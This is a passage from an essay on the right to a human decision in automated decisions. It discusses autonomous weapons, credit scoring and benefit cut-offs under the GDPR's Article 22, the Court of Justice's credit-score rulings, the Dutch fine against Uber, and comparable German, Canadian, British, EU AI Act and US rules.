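Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but doubts that dignity is the best argument for it. People use the word in several senses, including a worth that nobody can lose and a standing that humiliation can take away. Autonomous weapons violate dignity in many of these senses, but so do other weapons that cause terrible suffering. She is more convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. A soldier might realise that insurgents are burying their dead, or that someone has forced a child to carry a rifle,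 while a robot would miss it. This argument is clearer than the one from dignity, but it depends on what machines can do. Sharkey saw no good reason in 2018 to expect them to acquire the necessary understanding, but AI has since advanced so quickly that her argument is a risky basis for a permanent ban.

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers without considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench does not judge anyone's case, so if premise 2 applied on the battlefield, it would rule out artillery as well as robots. Policing is different. The ICRC's *autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) reports that Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". In UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he stressed that a state's relationship with people under its protection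 is very different from its relationship with wartime enemies. A police robot that shot a suspect would kill someone whom the state had a duty to protect and whose conduct an officer should have assessed. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger in policing than in battle, although the victim loses just as much in both.

### Drawing the line by domain

Some people would rather name the areas that need a human than weigh features case by case. Pope Leo XIV (2026) took this approach in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican on 30 October. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that he insisted on "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of any decision that affects people's lives or freedom or involves the use of force. He urged states meeting in Geneva that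 November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In August, the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross had also called for a binding treaty, warning that the autonomous targeting of humans would cross "a moral red line".

A line drawn by domain is easy to understand, and a manufacturer cannot get around it by publishing a better error rate. But it covers some decisions that hardly anyone wants to slow down, such as emergency braking and automatic adjustments to a patient's oxygen, because they affect human life. It may also leave out decisions about the disability benefit, which need not involve force or detention even if the claimant depends on the benefit for daily care.

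What the Pope's principle allows depends on what "oversight" means. If a person must approve each decision, the principle would forbid automatic emergency braking. If people need only supervise the system as a whole, it might permit a weapon that chooses its own targets, even though he wants states to ban such weapons. The sensible reading is that oversight should take different forms in different cases, and we then need urgency, discretion and the other factors to decide which form applies.

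### Whether rights can be graded

Matching human involvement to the features of a case gives some rights less protection than others. Orwat and colleagues object to this approach in AI regulation. They regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries that states may cross only in narrowly defined circumstances, so they think ranking violations from trivial to serious is a mistake. A regulator that concentrates on high-risk systems leaves people affected by other systems less protected, although their rights are just as real. Accepting an error rate can also mean accepting that a certain percentage of people will suffer discrimination.

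But an institution can match safeguards to the stakes without treating some rights as weaker than others. A driver who pays a wrongful £100 fine has as good a claim to a refund as an innocent prisoner has to release, yet few people think the driver should get a jury. Low-stakes decisions can still wrong many people when there are enough of them. If 1 percent of decisions are mistaken, a million speeding fines include 10,000 wrongful ones, while 10,000 detentions include 100. A state that automates fines should therefore make appeals easy and pay refunds promptly.

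Trading a right against a benefit such as lower costs is harder to defend. Orwat and colleagues accept that states can balance many rights against other aims, but only with a legal basis, a legitimate aim, no less intrusive alternative and a proportionate result. They exclude human dignity from balancing. Under these conditions, an agency cannot justify restricting a right just by adding up the advantages. Suppose an agency wants software to stop disability benefits immediately because this is cheaper. It could keep much of the saving by letting software select the cases and paying claimants until an official decides. Because this alternative is less intrusive, the agency cannot claim that stopping the money at once is necessary.

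If a human decision is part of dignity itself, it cannot be balanced against other interests, and anyone who believes this must demand a human decision even for a speeding fine. Susienka avoids that result by claiming the right only in some high-stakes cases and asking the public to decide which. She is therefore also grading cases by their stakes, so the objection applies to her as much as to people who favour automation.

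Both sides also have to say who should assess the risk. Courts and legislatures normally decide how far one right may give way to another. A company that assesses the risk of its own system takes over part of that decision, and it saves money if it rates the risk as low.

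## How laws match human involvement to the stakes

Laws differ in who judges how much a decision matters. In Canada, federal departments rate their own software with a questionnaire. Germany's parliament made discretion the test, while the European Union left courts and regulators to decide which effects on a person are serious enough to count. Some of these laws involve a person in individual cases, as defenders of answerability want, while others mainly regulate the system, as Huq prefers.

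### Article 22 and where it came from

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them.

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government offices and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law was therefore stricter with courts from the start. It was also stricter than the ruling in *State v. Loomis*, where Wisconsin's justices let a risk score count as one factor among several.

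In 1995 an EU directive extended a version of the rule to every member state. The European Commission had warned in 1992, when explaining a draft, that a computer's output looks so objective that officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. But officials can defer to software even when they sign every decision, so a rule about solely automated decisions only partly addressed that worry.

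The 1995 directive also treated approvals and refusals differently. A company could use software alone to approve someone's request for a contract, but automated refusals required safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view. The GDPR dropped this distinction.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, as refusing a social benefit does. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers both the loan refusal and the end of the disability benefit, even though only the benefit claimant has a right to the money. A separate 2016 directive applies when police or criminal courts detain someone. It prohibits solely automated decisions with an "adverse" legal effect unless a law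 authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The word "adverse" suggests that the drafters were thinking of software that jails defendants rather than releases them.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token human review does not take a decision outside the article. The authorities also read it as a ban that organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

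The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, though the EU's Court of Justice has since indicated that these must include the same safeguards.

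Stricter conditions apply to health, ethnicity and other sensitive data, which software may use for these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. An agency that ends disability benefits by computer can hardly avoid using health data, so it would need a law that authorises the system and a substantial public interest in using it, and saving staff time might not qualify.

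Without its exceptions, Article 22 would come close to premise 2. But the consent exception lets the decision subject waive the protection, and the exception for national law lets a parliament waive it for everyone. Read strictly, premise 2 means that no parliament could make it legitimate to end a benefit without anyone considering the case. Tasioulas's position fits Article 22 better, because the article's safeguards give people someone who can answer for the decision. They do so only if the person who intervenes decides the case afresh, which the article does not explicitly require.

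### Two rulings on credit scores

A woman's bank refused her a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

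On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from either company, because the credit bureau would have said it had decided nothing and the bank did not know how the bureau had reached the score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign off on decisions that simply follow the score. But the judges did not say how much a lender must rely on a score before the article applies, and it is unclear what human intervention should then involve. An employee of the bureau can check the score and answer for it but cannot grant the loan, so the applicant may have nobody who answers for the refusal.

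The second case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a copy of a complex algorithm would not, because the customer could not understand it. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

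This ruling goes further than the Houston one, which let SAS keep its secrets. It also addresses Tasioulas's worry about justifications that come after the decision, because the explanation has to describe what the software did. But the explanation does not have to give a good reason. A lender that rejected people for their postcodes could comply with the ruling by telling them so, though they would then know what to challenge under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

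### Uber's deactivated drivers

Breaching Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

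Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions "first". The timing matters because a suspended driver loses income immediately, before any review on request. The fine came more than three years after the last incident, so it is more useful as a warning to other companies than as a remedy for these drivers.

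Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, has chosen automated recruitment decisions for joint enforcement in 2027.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Beyond Simplification*, a critique by the digital rights network EDRi, explains that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make the same decision.

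The change to "necessary" matters to lenders. If automation is necessary only when people cannot do the work, few lenders can use the exception, since loan officers did this work long before computers. The 2017 guidelines gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and needs software to make a shortlist, which might qualify. Under the Commission's wording, a bank with a dozen loan applications a day could automate every decision. Applicants could still ask for a human afterwards, but the bank would not have to explain why no human had made the decision. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in employment and credit. The change would matter less to the disability claimant, because a benefits agency would usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

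National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the change and then accepted part of it. Cyprus, which chaired the talks, left it out of a draft in February 2026, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed its removal. A milder version returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note accompanying the new draft, explains that the draft kept the prohibition and all three exceptions. The draft moved the easier test of necessity into a recital, one of the explanatory passages before a law's articles. Recitals can influence how courts interpret the articles but are not binding.

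Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that this removed the Commission's most useful clarification from the binding text. He also objects that the Council's May draft would have the European Data Protection Board specify criteria for these decisions, because he thinks data protection authorities already interpret the GDPR too broadly. Supporters of human decisions worry instead that if courts follow the recital, lenders will get much of what the Commission proposed, even though Article 22 still looks like a ban.

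The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany objected to the new cookie rules, among other things, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, so the original Article 22 was still in force in December 2026.

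### Germany's limit on discretion

Under German administrative law, whether a decision can be fully automated depends less on how much it affects someone than on how much judgement it requires. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let software issue a decision without an official only if a legal provision allows it and the rule being applied leaves no discretion or margin of assessment. Discretion is freedom to choose what to do once the law's conditions are met, while a margin of assessment is room to judge whether a vague condition is met.

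This test does not depend on the severity of the decision. Software may refuse someone a large sum if the rule is mechanical and a law permits automation, but it may not decide a trivial request that calls for discretion. Tasioulas's distinction between answering for a system and answering for a decision supports this approach, because the two hardly differ when a rule leaves no room for judgment.

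Tax and social benefits have more flexible rules. Software may decide a benefit case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated procedure would miss. German tax returns have a field where taxpayers can describe anything they think an official should look at, and filling it in is a reason for an official to handle the return. A field like that would have helped the amputee who was assessed for a caregiver, but it is less helpful to people who do not realise their case is unusual.

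Under these rules, software could presumably end a benefit because the claimant had reached pension age, but an official would almost certainly have to decide whether a claimant is still unable to work. The rules bind only public authorities, so a German bank's automated loan refusals fall under Article 22 instead.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, grades federal systems by the stakes of their decisions. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the answers determine an impact level from I to IV. The levels reflect how much the decisions affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and whether anyone can undo the effects. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

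Because departments score themselves, they have some influence over whether they need a human. Suppose a department's answers about a system earn 56 percent of the possible impact points, which puts the system in level III (51 to 75 percent). If the department also earns at least 80 percent of the points for precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias, the impact score falls by 15 percent, to about 48 percent. The system then drops to level II, and the department may let software decide.

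Huq could defend this discount, since a well-tested system is less likely to make mistakes. But the discount makes no sense if the human is there to answer for the decision, because testing for bias does not give the claimant anyone to hold responsible. With this discount, the directive grades decisions partly by their stakes and partly by how carefully the department built its software. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least see how a department justified its rating.

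Ending a federal disability pension would probably fall under level III or IV, so an official would have to decide before payments stopped. The directive does not cover bank loans. It is also an internal government policy, not a statute, so a claimant may find it hard to enforce in court.

### Britain's move to safeguards

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to leave significant decisions to software if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

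A British lender can therefore let a computer refuse a loan without showing that automation is necessary or asking for consent. The Act is close to the permissive view but adds review on request. The type of data is a poor guide to the stakes, since a bank can refuse someone a mortgage without using any sensitive data.

The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and it lets ministers specify what "meaningful" means. This could be an advantage if ministers set demanding standards for how much time and authority a reviewer must have. If they set low standards, many decisions would escape the safeguards after only a cursory human review.

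The disability benefit comes under the stricter rule because it involves health data. The Social Security Act 1998 had already provided some of the necessary authority by allowing a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. That official answers for the computer, but no person has judged whether the claimant can work. To get such a judgement, she has to ask the department to reconsider and then, if necessary, appeal to a tribunal.

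### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes rating people's creditworthiness and deciding whether to grant, reduce or withdraw public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

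None of this requires a person to consider every case. A lender could comply by having a trained team monitor the software's overall performance and step in when something looks wrong. The oversight duty is therefore closer to Adams-Prassl's human "above the loop" than to premise 2. Huq would probably welcome the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and data quality. Because reviewers often miss mistakes, these requirements probably do more to prevent them than the oversight duty does.

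The EU's legislators listed the high-risk uses in the AI Act rather than letting companies choose them. But a supplier may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A program like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed formula, would probably not be covered, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not a system counts as AI.

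The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The Council gave final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. So in December 2026, neither the lender nor the benefits agency had to follow these rules yet.

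### American courts and states

American courts began matching procedure to the stakes before anyone proposed a right to a human decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped someone's welfare payments, because the recipient might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. The justices weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. They noted that people did not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, and that decisions relied largely on medical reports.

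This test favours accurate software, because a lower risk of mistakes reduces the need for other procedures. It does not obviously account for the value of being judged by someone who can answer for the decision. The claimant would still get her hearing, but she might go months without money first.

Several states let people object to automated decisions. Since 2023, Virginia consumers have been able to opt out of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of such profiling, learn the reason for it and have the decision reconsidered if the data were wrong. But neither law applies to banks or state agencies. Virginia's law counts lending decisions as significant but exempts the financial institutions that do most lending.

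California has a narrower and stronger rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Software may still approve care, so the law requires a human only where the patient has most to lose.

California's broader rules on automated decisions are due to apply to businesses from 1 January 2027, Rijo notes. They will not cover state benefits agencies.

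### What the laws require in the two cases

The table applies if software would otherwise make the decision alone, and if the disability benefit involves health data and a judgement about whether the claimant can work.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Loan refusal | End of disability benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force; change under negotiation | Needs contractual necessity, legal authority or explicit consent; human on request | Needs legal authority and substantial public interest, or explicit consent; human on request |
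| German administrative law | In force | Does not apply | An official decides |
| Canadian directive | In force | Does not apply | An official decides at levels III and IV |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | In force | Software may decide; human on request | Stricter conditions for health data; human on request |
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 | Trained staff oversee the system | Trained staff oversee the system |
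| Virginia and Minnesota | In force | Banks exempt | State agencies exempt |

More than one of these laws can apply to a single decision. A German agency must comply with both Article 22 and German administrative law, and will have to follow the AI Act if its software counts as AI. The German and Canadian rules come closest to requiring an official to decide before disability payments stop. Every law that applies to the loan lets the lender automate the decision in at least some circumstances.

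### Whether a human right is emerging

All these rules are national or regional. Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* that a right to a human decision-maker is emerging at the international level. In earlier work with Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, he described how human rights adapt to digital life. States first apply existing rights, such as freedom of expression, to the internet, and later they may recognise rights that nobody needed before. A right to a human decision could develop this way, as regional rules such as Article 22 gradually become a standard for every state.

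No global human rights treaty mentions a right to a human decision-maker. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles people to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and its drafters in 1966 presumably assumed that humans would sit on it. That gives a right to a human judge some basis in existing law, but it does not help someone applying for a loan, because a bank is not a tribunal.

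The right could also become part of customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty. Most states would have to follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. Versions of Article 22 have spread well beyond Europe, but they differ. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject a decision made by software alone if it has a major effect on them. Brazil lets people ask for a review of an automated decision, but in 2019 its government removed a requirement that a human carry out the review. A Council of Europe convention, revised in 2018, protects people from significant automated decisions made without considering their views. Software that reads a claimant's letter and responds to it might meet that standard.

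Exceptions do not by themselves defeat Shany's argument, because people can waive many human rights and states can limit them by law. A bigger problem for the argument is that some laws are becoming more permissive. Britain has replaced its general ban with safeguards, and the EU is considering an easier test for one of its exceptions. Most of these laws let people challenge an important decision made by software. They differ much more on whether a human should have made the decision in the first place, so a right to challenge automated decisions is more likely to become a human right than a right to a human decision is.
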